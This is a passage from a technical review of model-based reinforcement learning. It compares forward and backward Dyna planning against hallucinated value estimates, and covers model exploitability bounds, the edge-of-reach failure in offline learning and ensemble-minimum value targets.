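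### When the dynamics change

In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, to make a simulated two-legged figure walk, then changed the transition dynamics directly by doubling gravity or halving the strength of the motors. Yang compared an agent that kept its whole buffer of about 150,000 transitions with one that cut the buffer to the most recent 10,000.

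| Change | Average score, all data kept | Average score, old data dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 256 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | 173 | 467 |

The scores cover frames 30,000 to 90,000 after the change. An agent that kept all its data would still have had more old than new transitions at the end of that period. A third agent kept its data but replaced its dynamics model with an untrained one. It eventually scored nearly as well as the agent that dropped its old data, but recovered more slowly because it had to relearn the dynamics.

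When gravity rose by only 50%, the result reversed. The agent that kept its old data recovered to about 900, roughly its score before the change, while the agent that discarded its old data levelled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still valid. All runs started from the same trained agent and used a single task, so the size of change at which discarding data begins to help could differ in other settings. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares permanent changes with recurring ones and also finds that the value of old data depends on the size and timing of the change.

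### Repair with data from the current policy

A model that is accurate on its training data can still be wrong in situations that a new policy leads to. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, studied this in a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers. Kieto trained the policy only on simulated episodes of 1,400 time steps, and used real games to train the model and to choose which versions of the policy to keep.

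The model predicted the right number of tower falls on its original data, but 1.79 times the actual number in games played by the final policy. Kieto then ran a continuous loop in which a quarter of every training batch came from the current policy's 100 most recent games. This reduced the ratio to 1.16, and the error in the heroes' predicted positions after 200 time steps fell from 22.8 to 9.7 cells. None of the models had trained on the games that Kieto used for this comparison.

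To measure the effect of the repair, Kieto froze the old and new models and trained policies in each, using the same method and starting point. Policies trained in the old model won 49.0% of their games as the radiant team, one of the two sides, and policies trained in the new model won 58.2%. The best policy from the full loop won 70.2%.

The repaired model still predicted only 42% of the real number of hero deaths and 17% of the stuns, and it placed almost none of the stuns at the right moment. It predicted about the right number of heals, but nearly always at the wrong time. The policy won no games when it played the other side, dire, although the game's built-in opponent also lost every game as dire when it played against itself.

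The deaths that the model failed to predict cast doubt on the idea that optimistic errors correct themselves. In the 20 radiant games that Kieto analysed in detail, the final policy's heroes died about 31 times per game, so the model had plenty of examples. It still predicted fewer than half of the deaths, and the policy took too many risks. Kieto doesn't establish why the error persisted. Limited capacity is one possibility, since the network had only 0.66 million weights.

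New data also did not keep training stable. Early runs of the loop repeatedly reached about 30 wins in 60 radiant games, then fell to between 0 and 8 within a few policy updates. The policy was learning to avoid fights, and no measurement inside the simulation showed the decline. Training became stable after Kieto removed the penalty for dying and added one for straying from the policy that had done best in real games.

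Sommer and Schilling tried a similar repair on their robot-arm models, one of which had predicted that the gripper could carry a cube it had missed. They ran their planner in the simulated environment and collected 3,600 episodes per round, including failures. They retrained the model on an equal mix of these episodes and the original expert data, with an extra penalty that kept the model's compressed representation of each image close to the previous one. They then retrained the planner.

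| Model | Success before | Success after | Round chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | First |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | Second |

An arm that did nothing succeeded in 56% of these episodes, so raw success rates understate the gains. As a share of the possible improvement over doing nothing, PLDM rose from 66.6% to 84.8% and LeWorldModel from 83.4% to 88.6%. A second round of retraining gave LeWorldModel no further benefit. Its false grasps became much less common but did not disappear, and Sommer and Schilling don't know when such errors return. They also retrained the planner, so the higher success rates can't be attributed to correcting the false grasps alone.

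### Which errors correct themselves

New data are most likely to correct a model error if the error makes an action look better than it is, the agent can test that action, and the model can learn the result without becoming less accurate elsewhere. The falsely predicted step into Borderworld's wall can meet all three conditions. If the border has a high estimated value, the agent keeps trying the step, and a network can represent the wall. The values on the floor can recover once the model has learned from enough bumps into the wall, but until then the agent may keep using hallucinated values.

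Errors that make an action look worse than it is can last indefinitely, because the agent has no reason to try the action unless exploration or a bonus leads it there. Errors that make an action look better than it is can also persist if the model is frozen, if outdated transitions outnumber new ones, or if the network can't represent the correct result along with the other transitions it has to predict.

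No real transition starts inside the wall, so real experience can never directly test the model's predictions from there. These predictions stop affecting single-step planning once the model no longer predicts a step into the wall. A longer rollout can still use them if an error at any step takes it inside.

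## Four ways of planning, compared by experiment

A model can take a long time to unlearn a false prediction, and some models never do. A designer can leave the model alone and change the planning updates so that they never use a simulated state's value in the target for a real state. Aminmansour and colleagues designed such a method and compared it with three older ways of planning. Their comparison is the most direct test of whether hallucinated values cause Dyna agents to fail.

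### The hallucinated value hypothesis

Jafferjee first hypothesized that planning updates may impair learning if they move the values of real states towards those of simulated states. In *Hallucinating Value*, Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020) stated more firmly that such updates impede learning a good policy, and attributed the problem to hallucinated states. In 2024, Aminmansour and colleagues kept the hypothesis but widened the explanation to include rarely visited states. The wider version applies to more environments, but it weakens the claim that real experience can't correct the values of simulated states, because an agent can visit a rare state more often.

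The hypothesis can't hold for every simulated state, as a literal reading would have it, because Holland and colleagues' agents gained most from long rollouts when the model was perfect. Jafferjee limits the claim to imperfect models, and the experiments test it in that form.

### Forwards or backwards, one step or several

The models described so far are successor models, which predict the state that follows an action. A predecessor model instead takes a state and the action that led to it, and predicts the state before the action. For cell 4 of the corridor and the action East, it should return cell 3. The agent can then update the value of moving East from cell 3.

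Prioritised sweeping (1993) plans backwards. When the value of a state changes, the agent adds that state's predecessors to a queue and updates them in order of priority. Value updates therefore spread back from the goal without the agent having to walk the route again. If the model is a neural network, some of the predecessors it predicts may be positions inside a wall.

The designer also chooses between one-step and multi-step updates. A one-step update bootstraps from the next state, while a multi-step update adds up the rewards over several steps and bootstraps from the last state. Combining these choices gives four planning methods.

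| Planning method | State whose value changes | State that supplies the bootstrap value | Do simulated states get updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step successor | The latest state in the rollout, which is real at first and simulated later | The newly predicted next state | Yes, if the rollout continues |
| Multi-step successor | The real state where the rollout began | The newly predicted next state | No |
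| One-step predecessor | The newly predicted earlier state | The state just after it, which is real at first and simulated later | Yes |
| Multi-step predecessor | The newly predicted earlier state | The real state from which the agent began working backwards | Yes |

The rest of the algorithm is the same for all four. The agent learns from each real transition by Q-learning and puts the transition in the planning queue. It then takes out the item with the highest priority, extends it by one simulated step for each possible action, makes the updates and returns the longer trajectories to the queue. A setting $\beta$, between 0 and 1, reduces the priority of longer trajectories by multiplying the size of the error by $\beta^n$ after $n$ simulated steps. There is no reduction when $\beta=1$, and no trajectory gets a second simulated step when $\beta=0$.

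Sutton's original Dyna-Q is one-step successor planning with $\beta=0$. Jafferjee notes that one-step predecessor planning with $\beta=1$ is equivalent to prioritised sweeping. Multi-step successor planning is less common, but Yao and colleagues used a version of it in 2009 with a linear model that predicted several steps ahead at once. Aminmansour and colleagues found no earlier Dyna method that combined a predecessor model with multi-step updates.

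### How the bootstrap value stays real

Suppose the agent in the five-cell corridor has just stepped West from cell 2 to cell 1, and every estimate inside the wall is 1. Both successor methods simulate another step West, into cell 0. The one-step method then gives West in cell 1 a target of 0.9, and the multi-step method gives West in cell 2 a target of 0.81. The correct value is 0.5905 in both cases. A longer rollout can carry the false value directly to a cell deep inside the floor, so Jafferjee expected the multi-step method to do even more harm.

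Now suppose the agent plans backwards from cell 1. The model predicts that a step East into cell 1 began in cell 0. If values are stored in a table, updating East in cell 0 does no harm, because the agent will never visit that cell. But planning may then go back a second step, with the model predicting that a step West into cell 0 began in cell 1. The one-step method now updates a real cell from a simulated one. The value of East in cell 0 has already moved towards 0.5905, but if West in cell 0 still has its starting value of 1, the maximum is 1 and the target for West in cell 1 is again 0.9.

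The multi-step method takes the same two steps back to the same real cell, but its target adds the two rewards, both 0, and bootstraps from real cell 1, where the agent began. If the best value there is the correct 0.6561, the target is 0.81 × 0.6561, or about 0.53. That is slightly below the correct 0.5905, so it doesn't draw the agent to the wall.

In general, let $x_0$ be the real state where backward planning starts and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the predicted predecessors, with $\hat r_k$ the predicted reward for moving from $x_k$ to $x_{k-1}$. The one-step target for $x_k$ is

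$$\hat r_k+\gamma V(x_{k-1})$$

and the multi-step target is

$$\hat r_k+\gamma \hat r_{k-1}+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}\hat r_1+\gamma^k V(x_0)$$

The sum grows by one reward with each step back, so the bootstrap value always comes from $x_0$. A sum with a fixed length of $n$ rewards would instead end with $\gamma^n V(x_{k-n})$, and $x_{k-n}$ would be a simulated state whenever $k > n$. With $n=2$, for example, the third predecessor would take its value from $x_1$, which may lie inside the wall.

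With a successor model, the growing sum updates only the real starting state, so planning never lowers the values of states inside the wall. A fixed-length sum would move along the rollout and update simulated states too.

Keeping the bootstrap value real doesn't correct the model's false routes. In the earlier example, the goal is behind a wall one cell thick, and the real route around the wall takes ten steps. Working back from the goal, a model that ignores the wall predicts a predecessor inside the wall, with a reward of 1, and then a real cell in front of the wall. The multi-step target for stepping into the wall from that cell is 0.9 even without any hallucinated value, but the best real route from there is worth only 0.39. Borderworld's border offers no shortcut to the goal, so this weakness can't appear in an experiment there.

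### The test in Borderworld

Aminmansour and colleagues used the 42-by-42 grid and the model described earlier. The model was perfect except for planted errors that let the agent step from the floor into the border and from one border cell to another. The agents stored their values in a table whose entries all started at 1. Each agent took 250,000 real steps and, after each one, did a round of planning that simulated all four actions. The results are averages over 30 runs, using the best of six step sizes and eight values of $\beta$ for each method.

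The experiment also included a version of one-step predecessor planning with $\beta=0$, called uniterated. It stops after one step back, so it only updates a predicted state from a real one.

| Planning method | Do real states take values from simulated ones? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-step successor | Yes | Failed |
| Multi-step successor | Yes | Failed |
| One-step predecessor, $\beta$ above 0 | Yes, from the second step back | Failed |
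| One-step predecessor, uniterated | No | Succeeded |
| Multi-step predecessor | No | Succeeded |

The three methods that failed earned some reward early on and then almost none. After 100,000 steps, they had high value estimates on the floor near the border. Maps of the estimates showed no such contamination for the two successful methods. In Jafferjee and colleagues' 2020 version of the experiment, with 10 runs per method, both successful methods also outperformed Q-learning without a model.

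Maps from earlier in training, in Jafferjee's thesis, show when the damage appeared. With one-step successor planning, the values on the floor had fallen by step 5,000 while those in the border stayed high, and by step 20,000 the high values had spread onto the floor. With one-step predecessor planning and $\beta=0.9$, the values on the floor still looked fairly accurate at step 20,000. That agent was briefly ahead of Q-learning before it stopped earning rewards at about step 25,000. We would expect this delay if the contamination needs a second step back. One-step successor planning needs only one simulated step to bring the false value onto the floor, and it failed at every value of $\beta$, including 0.

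### Three benchmarks with learned models

In the Borderworld experiment, the model is wrong at the border and the values there are high by design. Aminmansour and colleagues used three standard tasks to test whether the problem also arises when these conditions are not arranged in advance. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. In Catcher, it moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. Puddleworld is a gridworld with continuous positions, where the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and a larger penalty for stepping into a puddle.

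For each task, the researchers trained a neural network as the model on 100,000 real transitions. They did not deliberately add errors to it. The agents computed values as weighted sums of features from a frozen network, as described earlier. The starting weights were random, so some states began with values that were too high and others with values that were too low.

With a fixed model, multi-step predecessor planning did best of the four main methods in Catcher and Puddleworld. The other three did worse in both than Q-learning without a model, so their planning updates hurt performance.

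The Cartpole results fit the hypothesis less well. Every method except multi-step successor planning outperformed Q-learning, including one-step successor planning and iterated one-step predecessor planning, which both update real states from simulated ones. Aminmansour and colleagues suggest that the task's structure is responsible. Each attempt starts with the pole balanced, and one-step updates near that point bootstrap from states where it is still balanced, which reinforces values that are correctly high.

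The uniterated method did well in Cartpole and Catcher but did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld. Aminmansour and colleagues think it passed values back too slowly because it goes back only one step at a time. That explains why it lost to multi-step predecessor planning, but not why it lost to Q-learning, which has no planning updates. The added updates must have hurt somehow, even though every bootstrap value came from a real state. They may have started from wrongly predicted states or used wrong rewards. Since all states share the same weights, an update at a false state can change the values of real ones.

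In a second round, the agents kept training the model on new data, updating it every 32 steps. Multi-step predecessor planning still did best in Catcher and Puddleworld, while the methods' results in Cartpole moved closer together. The new data generally helped the successor methods more than the predecessor methods, and it made some predecessor methods much worse. Continued training therefore didn't remove the failures within these runs, which lasted at most about 140,000 steps.

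### Sensitivity to the rollout setting

The setting $\beta$ controls the trade-off between more varied experience and compounding error. With a fixed model, multi-step predecessor planning with an intermediate $\beta$ gave the best result in each task. Small values of $\beta$ worked well in Cartpole.

When the model kept learning, some good results depended on a single setting. One-step successor planning did well in Cartpole with $\beta=0$ and very poorly with any other value. Multi-step successor planning did poorly at every value, including 0. With $\beta=0$, the two methods are nearly the same. After a real step from $s$ to $s'$, both simulate the next step to $\hat s''$ and bootstrap from its value, but the one-step method updates $s'$ and the multi-step method updates $s$. Since the one-step method did well, bootstrapping from a simulated state does not seem to be enough to cause failure.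 Aminmansour and colleagues suggest that the ten step sizes they tried may have suited the one-step method better.

Some of the benchmark results also changed between the thesis and the two papers.

| Method and task | Jafferjee's thesis | Jafferjee and colleagues | Aminmansour and colleagues, fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step successor, Cartpole | Good with $\beta$ up to 0.33 | Worse than Q-learning | Better than Q-learning |
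| One-step predecessor, iterated, Cartpole | Good at every $\beta$ | Worse than Q-learning | Better than Q-learning |
| One-step predecessor, uniterated, Puddleworld | Good | Better than Q-learning | Worse than Q-learning |
| Multi-step successor, all three tasks | Failed | Worse than Q-learning | No better than Q-learning |
| Multi-step predecessor, all three tasks | Best overall | Better than Q-learning | Better than Q-learning |

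The experiments differed in several ways. Jafferjee and colleagues started all the value weights at 0.1, while the later papers drew them at random. Jafferjee and colleagues also describe their models as learned online, whereas the thesis used models trained in advance. The methods also handled unwanted actions in multi-step trajectories differently. Still, the comparison between the two multi-step methods had the same outcome in every experiment. These methods are the clearest contrast in the design, because one always updates real states from simulated ones and the other never does. The one-step results were much less consistent across experiments.

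### What the control rules out

The uniterated method makes the Borderworld result much more convincing because it also succeeded, using one-step updates. This suggests that multi-step predecessor planning did not succeed only because summing several rewards spreads values faster. One-step predecessor planning failed when it took more than one step back, so planning backwards does not guarantee success. The Borderworld model was exact apart from the planted flaw, so the longer trajectories introduced no other prediction errors that could explain this failure.

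The same control is weaker in the benchmarks because comparing $\beta=0$ with higher values can't separate two effects of a second step back. That step lets real states take values from simulated ones, but it also feeds the model its own prediction, so ordinary errors can build up.

Multi-step predecessor planning has other advantages that could account for part of its lead. In tasks that end at a goal, it bootstraps more often from states near the goal, whose values may be easier to estimate. It also helps agents that compute their targets from an older copy of the value network, because a multi-step update includes a newly found reward directly, while a one-step update can't pass it on until the agent refreshes that copy. Jafferjee found that the multi-step method came close to its best performance in Puddleworld after about 2,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for one-step predecessor planning.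 In Catcher, it took about 32,000 steps to match what the one-step method achieved in 50,000. Either faster credit assignment or freedom from hallucinated values would produce such a lead.

Trajectory screening further complicates the comparison. A multi-step sum includes the rewards for every action the model simulated, so if one of those actions was pointless, the sum underestimates what the agent could earn by acting well. Jafferjee and colleagues dealt with this by weighting trajectories according to how well their actions matched the current policy. Aminmansour and colleagues instead cut trajectories at actions the agent would not currently choose, but always kept the first action because its value was the one they were updating.

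This cutting kept most Borderworld trajectories to two steps or fewer. It also explains why multi-step predecessor planning barely changed the values inside the border, although its design allows it to update them. A step out of the border leads to a lower value than a step to another border cell, so the agent doesn't rank it as the best action or extend the trajectory past it. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how the method would behave with long backward trajectories that contain false predictions.

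Aminmansour and colleagues also tried other screening rules in Borderworld. One updated on every trajectory and afterwards discarded those with unwanted actions, which gave much the same result. A stricter rule skipped every trajectory that was not entirely consistent with the current policy. Under this rule, the one-step methods made about five times as many updates as the multi-step ones, and uniterated predecessor planning overtook multi-step predecessor planning. Both still did better than the three methods that had failed before.

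Tuning leaves a similar uncertainty. The learning curves show each method at its best setting, chosen after the runs, so a designer who couldn't run the same search might get quite different results. For the methods that failed in Borderworld, the search makes the result stronger, because they failed at every setting tried.

The largest gap in the benchmark evidence is that nobody measured the hallucinations, which Aminmansour and colleagues acknowledge are hard to measure directly. They don't report how many predicted states were unreachable or rarely visited, or how far the values of those states were from those of the true next states. They infer hallucinated values from which methods failed. Wrong rewards, errors that build up over a rollout, and interference between shared weights could all produce part of that pattern. A more direct test would keep the model's rewards and the states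 it updates, but replace the value of each predicted next state with that of the true one. If the agent then recovered, the bootstrap values would have caused the failure.

The values of false states were also less arbitrary in the benchmarks than in Borderworld. Jafferjee points out that false states share weights with real ones, so real experience partly informs their values. He was surprised that planning still misled the agents. He was equally surprised that updating false states did not visibly harm the methods that bootstrap only from real states, since those updates also change the shared weights. The uniterated method's later failure in Puddleworld may be an example of this harm.

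### Why predecessor models are hard to define and learn

A successor model has a fixed target to learn. In the corridor, a step West from cell 2 ends in cell 1 however often the agent takes it. A predecessor model's target depends on the agent's behavior. A step West that ended in cell 1 could have begun in cell 2 or, if the agent bumped into the wall, in cell 1, and which is more likely depends on how often the agent steps West from each cell.

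Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020), in *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, express this dependence mathematically. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, the probability that the agent came from $s$, given that action $a$ led to $s'$, is

$$P_\pi(s\mid s',a)=\frac{d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,p(s,a,s')}{\sum_x d_\pi(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)\,p(x,a,s')}$$

The formula still depends on the policy even when the model receives the agent's action as an input. Suppose the agent steps West from cell 2 three times as often as it bumps West in cell 1. The correct prediction is then cell 2 with 75% probability and cell 1 with 25%. If the policy changes so that the two events become equally common, the correct prediction changes to 50% each, even though the environment is the same.

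Aminmansour and colleagues partly avoided the problem by collecting their training data with a fixed policy. They left open whether data from another policy would have made a more useful model. When they let the model continue learning, the data came from a policy that kept changing, which may be one reason some predecessor methods got worse. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this dependence on the policy a crucial disadvantage, especially when the agent is still trying to improve its policy.

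A network that gives a single prediction also averages over the possible predecessors, as it did over the outcomes on the slippery floor. With the 75% and 25% shares above, it would predict column 1.75, which doesn't exist. The same network design wouldn't have this problem as a successor model, because the corridor is deterministic going forwards. Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran a forward model alongside the backward one to keep track of which trajectories were possible.

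Averaging also breaks the value update itself. A successor model's average next state can serve in a target when values are linear in the features, because the average of the values equals the value of the average. In a backward update, the uncertain state is the one the agent is updating, so it affects both the size of the error and the direction in which the weights move. Suppose a predecessor has a single feature $\tilde x$, equally likely to be 0 or 2, and its value estimate is $w\tilde x$ with $w=1$. If the target is 1, the two possible updates, before multiplying by the step size, are

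$$(1-0)\times 0=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-2)\times 2=-2$$

The updates average −1, so $w$ should fall. An update computed from the average feature, 1, is (1 − 1) × 1 = 0 and leaves $w$ unchanged. Chelu and colleagues derive a valid average update for linear values, but it requires the model to learn three quantities, including the average products of the features.

Some inputs to the model have no correct output. No real step East ends in cell 1 of the corridor, because it would have to begin inside the wall. The planning methods still query the model for a predecessor for every action, and a network will return one, probably cell 0. More data can't correct this output, since no real transition has that input. The resulting change inside the wall is harmless when values are stored in a table and the planner uses multi-step predecessor updates, but in a value network with shared weights it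 could shift the values on the floor.

### Later work on backward models

Van Hasselt and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that updating the value of a false state should do less harm than using a false state's value to update a real one. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* repeats their argument that backward planning limits the damage while the model is poor and works like forward planning once the model is accurate.

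Chelu and colleagues tested when forward and backward planning are each more useful. They built chains in which each layer of states led only to the next, and measured how accurately the agent learned the states' values. With layers of 500, 50 and 5 states, backward planning did better, because what the agent learns about one state applies to many predecessors. When they reversed the layers to 5, 50 and 500, forward planning did better, because each state's value depends on many possible successors. An agent that plans backwards to avoid hallucinated values may therefore learn more slowly in an environment where states have many possible successors.

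In a small maze, they also made the agent's movements or rewards random. Errors in the backward model did less damage than errors in the forward model when movements were random, and backward planning found a good policy faster when rewards were random. With extremely random rewards, even the backward models became too inaccurate. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also reports that backward planning helps more than forward planning when transitions are random. These results support the idea that errors in a backward model are less harmful, but they don't isolate the effect of unreachable states.

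Other methods use backward models without bootstrapping from the predicted states. In recall traces (Goyal et al., 2019), an agent generates trajectories backwards from a chosen state and then learns to imitate the actions in them. *Backward Learning for Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2023) also turns backward trajectories into demonstrations, and notes that backward models are a small part of research on model-based reinforcement learning. A false transition in a demonstration can still teach the agent a route that doesn't exist. *Looking Backward* (2024) points out that the 2023 method relies heavily on the quality of its backward model and was tested only on fairly simple mazes.

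*BiTrajDiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate states both before and after a recorded one. Separate networks then fill in the actions and rewards to produce a dataset of simulated transitions for offline learning. Working backwards does not by itself protect value estimates from model errors, because an agent that made ordinary one-step updates on these transitions would still bootstrap from simulated states.

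*Σ-LeWM* (2026) uses backward prediction only to train a robot's world model. The network learns to predict the earlier state from the later one and the action, which shapes how it represents camera images. The robot still plans with the forward model alone.

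## Failure with an exact model

The planners in the Borderworld and benchmark experiments all used flawed models. An agent can also fail when its model is exact, because a value estimate can be wrong for two separate reasons. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the correct value in the real environment, and $Q_M(s,a)$ the value the agent would compute if it planned perfectly in its model. The error in an estimate is then

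$$Q(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)=\big[Q_M(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)\big]+\big[Q(s,a)-Q_M(s,a)\big]$$

The first bracket is the error due to a wrong model. The second is the gap between the agent's estimate and the value its model implies. This gap can arise when a target includes a value that no update has ever changed.

In the five-cell corridor, suppose the model predicts that West from cell 1 leads into the wall, and that the agent then stays inside the wall and earns nothing. Perfect planning with this model would value that step at 0, well below its correct value of 0.5905, so the false prediction alone would keep the agent away from the wall. But if the cell behind the wall still has its starting value of 1, the estimate for the step is 0.9. The wrong model contributes −0.59 to the error and the untrained value contributes +0.9, for the total of 0.31 found earlier.

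### How much a wrong model can change a policy's value

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002, limits the first bracket. It measures the model's error by the largest share of probability that the model $\hat p$ assigns to the wrong next states, for any state and action:

$$\delta=\tfrac12\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|p(s,a,s')-\hat p(s,a,s')\big|$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them correctly. A real and a simulated agent start in the same state and follow the same policy. If we match their chance outcomes as closely as possible, they part with probability at most $\delta$ at each step, so after $t$ steps they have parted with probability at most $1-(1-\delta)^t$. From then on, their rewards differ by at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted differences limits the gap between the policy's real value $J$ and its value in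 the model, $\hat J$:

$$|J-\hat J|\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[1-(1-\delta)^t\big]=\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\delta)}$$

This is the tightest possible form of the lemma, which Lobel and Parr proved in 2024 and which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds on. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, the two values differ by at most 0.83, out of a maximum possible value of 10. With $\gamma=0.99$ and the same model error, the bound rises to about 50 out of 100, because the agents have more time to diverge before discounting makes rewards negligible.

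The lemma is little help in the corridor. The model predicts with certainty that the agent will end in cell 0 when the real step ends in cell 1, so $\delta$ is 1, even though the other nine predictions are correct. The limit is then 9, far more than the value of any state in the corridor.

### When a model ranks policies in the wrong order

Errors in value estimates do no harm if the better policy still ranks higher. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two transition models exploitable if some policy $\pi$ is strictly better than another policy $\pi'$ under one model and strictly worse under the other. For example, walking straight through a thin wall is better than going around it under a model that omits the wall, but worse under one that includes it.

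The paper's main theorem is that almost every imperfect model reverses the order of some pair of policies. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies as the real environment does, and cases where every policy is equally good. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If a change raises the policy's value in the model but lowers it in the real environment, or vice versa, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. If no policy has such a change, the model and the environment must rank all policies the same way.

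The theorem applies to any set that contains some policy and all policies close enough to it. The set of nearly optimal policies is one such set, so a designer can't avoid reversals by considering only good policies. But the reversals may be too small to matter. The simulation lemma limits their size. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$, if the two models rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, the policies' values differ by at most 0.83 in at least one of the models.

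Both results concern the exact values of policies under each model, not the agent's estimates of them, so neither covers an estimate that has never been updated. The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable, which is false for a position inside a wall. With an exact model, $\delta$ is 0, the limit is 0 and there are no reversals, so any remaining failure must come from the estimates or from how the agent uses them.

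### States at the edge of reach

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a failure with an exact model in offline learning. Most offline model-based methods adapt Model-Based Policy Optimization. They train the model on the fixed dataset, then use the current policy to simulate $k$ steps at a time from recorded states. Designers keep $k$ small to limit compounding error, and the paper's main experiments used 1 or 5.

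In a rollout $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_k$, the last state supplies a target but gets no update, because the rollout never leaves it. That is usually harmless, because another rollout may pass through the same state sooner and continue from it. The exception is a state that some policy can reach at step $k$ but that no policy can reach earlier. If $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ is the probability of being in $s$ after $t$ steps under policy $\pi$, this means

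$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s)>0\ \text{ for some } \pi,\qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s)=0\ \text{ for every } \pi \text{ and every } t<k$$

Sims and colleagues call this an edge-of-reach state. The agent can generate unlimited simulated data and still never try an action there.

Value estimates in the corridor can be wrong even if the model predicts every move correctly, including the bump at the wall. Suppose the dataset covers only cells 3, 4 and 5, and rollouts from them last two steps. A rollout can reach cell 1 only on its last step, by going West twice from cell 3, so the agent never simulates a step out of cell 1. If values are stored in a table, cell 1 therefore keeps its starting value. If that value is 1 instead of the correct 0.6561, West from cell 2 has a target of 0.9, while East is worth only 0.729, so the agent moves away from the goal. With a starting value above 1.52, the agent would go West even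 from cell 5, one step from the goal.

The error shrinks slowly as it spreads to earlier states. Sims and colleagues show that an error $\epsilon$ at $s_k$ can add as much as $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the estimate at $s_t$. With $\gamma=0.99$, as much as 96% of the error reaches the estimate four steps earlier.

When value estimates are stored in a table, the error is limited because the value at the edge stays fixed. With neural networks, Sims and colleagues saw estimates grow beyond 10 billion. A likely reason is the self-excitation that Yue and colleagues studied, in which an update that raises a value estimate also raises the target for that estimate.

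### The test with exact dynamics

Sims and colleagues separated this problem from model errors by replacing the learned model with the real simulator and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. They tested MOBILE, a leading algorithm that lowers rewards where its predictions are uncertain. The tests used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets in which simulated bodies learn to run or hop. On D4RL's scale, a score of 100 corresponds to an expert. An exact model has no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears and all methods of this kind become the same algorithm.

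| Body and dataset | Score with learned model | Score with exact model |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

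All three Walker2d scores collapsed, while two of the HalfCheetah scores hardly changed, so short rollouts don't always cause failure. A designer with an exact simulator also wouldn't need to stop rollouts after a few steps. In practice, the risk is that rollouts stay short as models gradually improve, and that the penalties that had hidden the problem shrink as the models' uncertainty falls.

Sims and colleagues also argue that model errors don't explain the runaway estimates in ordinary training with learned models. With $\gamma=0.99$, an estimate of 10 billion would require rewards of about 100 million per step. On the Walker2d medium-expert data, the model's rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the real ones. This rules out false rewards as the cause, but the model could still have predicted false next states with inflated values. The test with exact dynamics is stronger evidence because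 it has neither false rewards nor false next states.

A second experiment tested the cause directly. The agent moved around a plane, and each action was added to its position, so the model was exact by construction. Rollouts started in a central square and stopped after 10 steps, while full episodes lasted 30. The agent improved at first. After about 25 rounds of training, it began to aim for places it had not tried, and after about 160 it was reaching edge-of-reach states. Its final policy moved toward an arbitrary spot at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

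Sims and colleagues then repeated the run but inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states. Those states made up only 0.4% of the states over training, yet correcting their values eliminated the failure. The benchmark experiments on hallucinated values did not include a test of this kind. Sims and colleagues could run one because their environment was simple enough that they knew the correct values.

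### What a better model changes at the wall

An exact model of the walled room produces no hallucinated states, so no target uses the value of the spot inside the wall. But the agent may still bootstrap from ordinary floor positions whose values have never been updated, as it did from cell 1 in the corridor.

An agent that acts in the room can correct the value of an overvalued spot on the floor by visiting it. An offline agent can't go there, and if its rollouts always stop at that spot, it can't test the value in simulation either. A better model therefore removes the targets that no real experience could correct, but it leaves those that go uncorrected because the rollouts never continue past them.

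### Taking the lowest of several estimates

The remedy that Sims and colleagues propose, Reach-Aware Value Learning, trains $N$ value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in every target:

$$Q^n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q^i(s',\pi(s'))\qquad n=1,\dots,N$$

The networks start with different random weights. Where they have had many updates, their estimates tend to be similar, so the minimum is close to any one of them. At the edge of reach, no updates bring the estimates together. If ten estimates are normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest is about 0.54 on average. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it is about 0.98. In the corridor, an estimate of 0.54 at cell 1 would be low enough for the agent in cell 2 to head for the goal.

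With the exact simulator, this method scored between 76.4 and 109.3 on the nine datasets, and 103.5 on Walker2d medium-expert. With learned models, it roughly matched the best earlier methods. For the exact simulator, Sims and colleagues retuned one setting, which controls how strongly the networks are pushed to differ. The penalty-based methods had no equivalent setting left to tune.

Taking the same minimum should also lower the value of a hallucinated state, since the networks have no real data there either. Like double Q-learning, it would have no effect if a designer started every network at the same high value. It also works against optimistic exploration, because it lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar states. That suits an offline agent, but an agent that still has to explore may miss good states.

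### The case for longer rollouts

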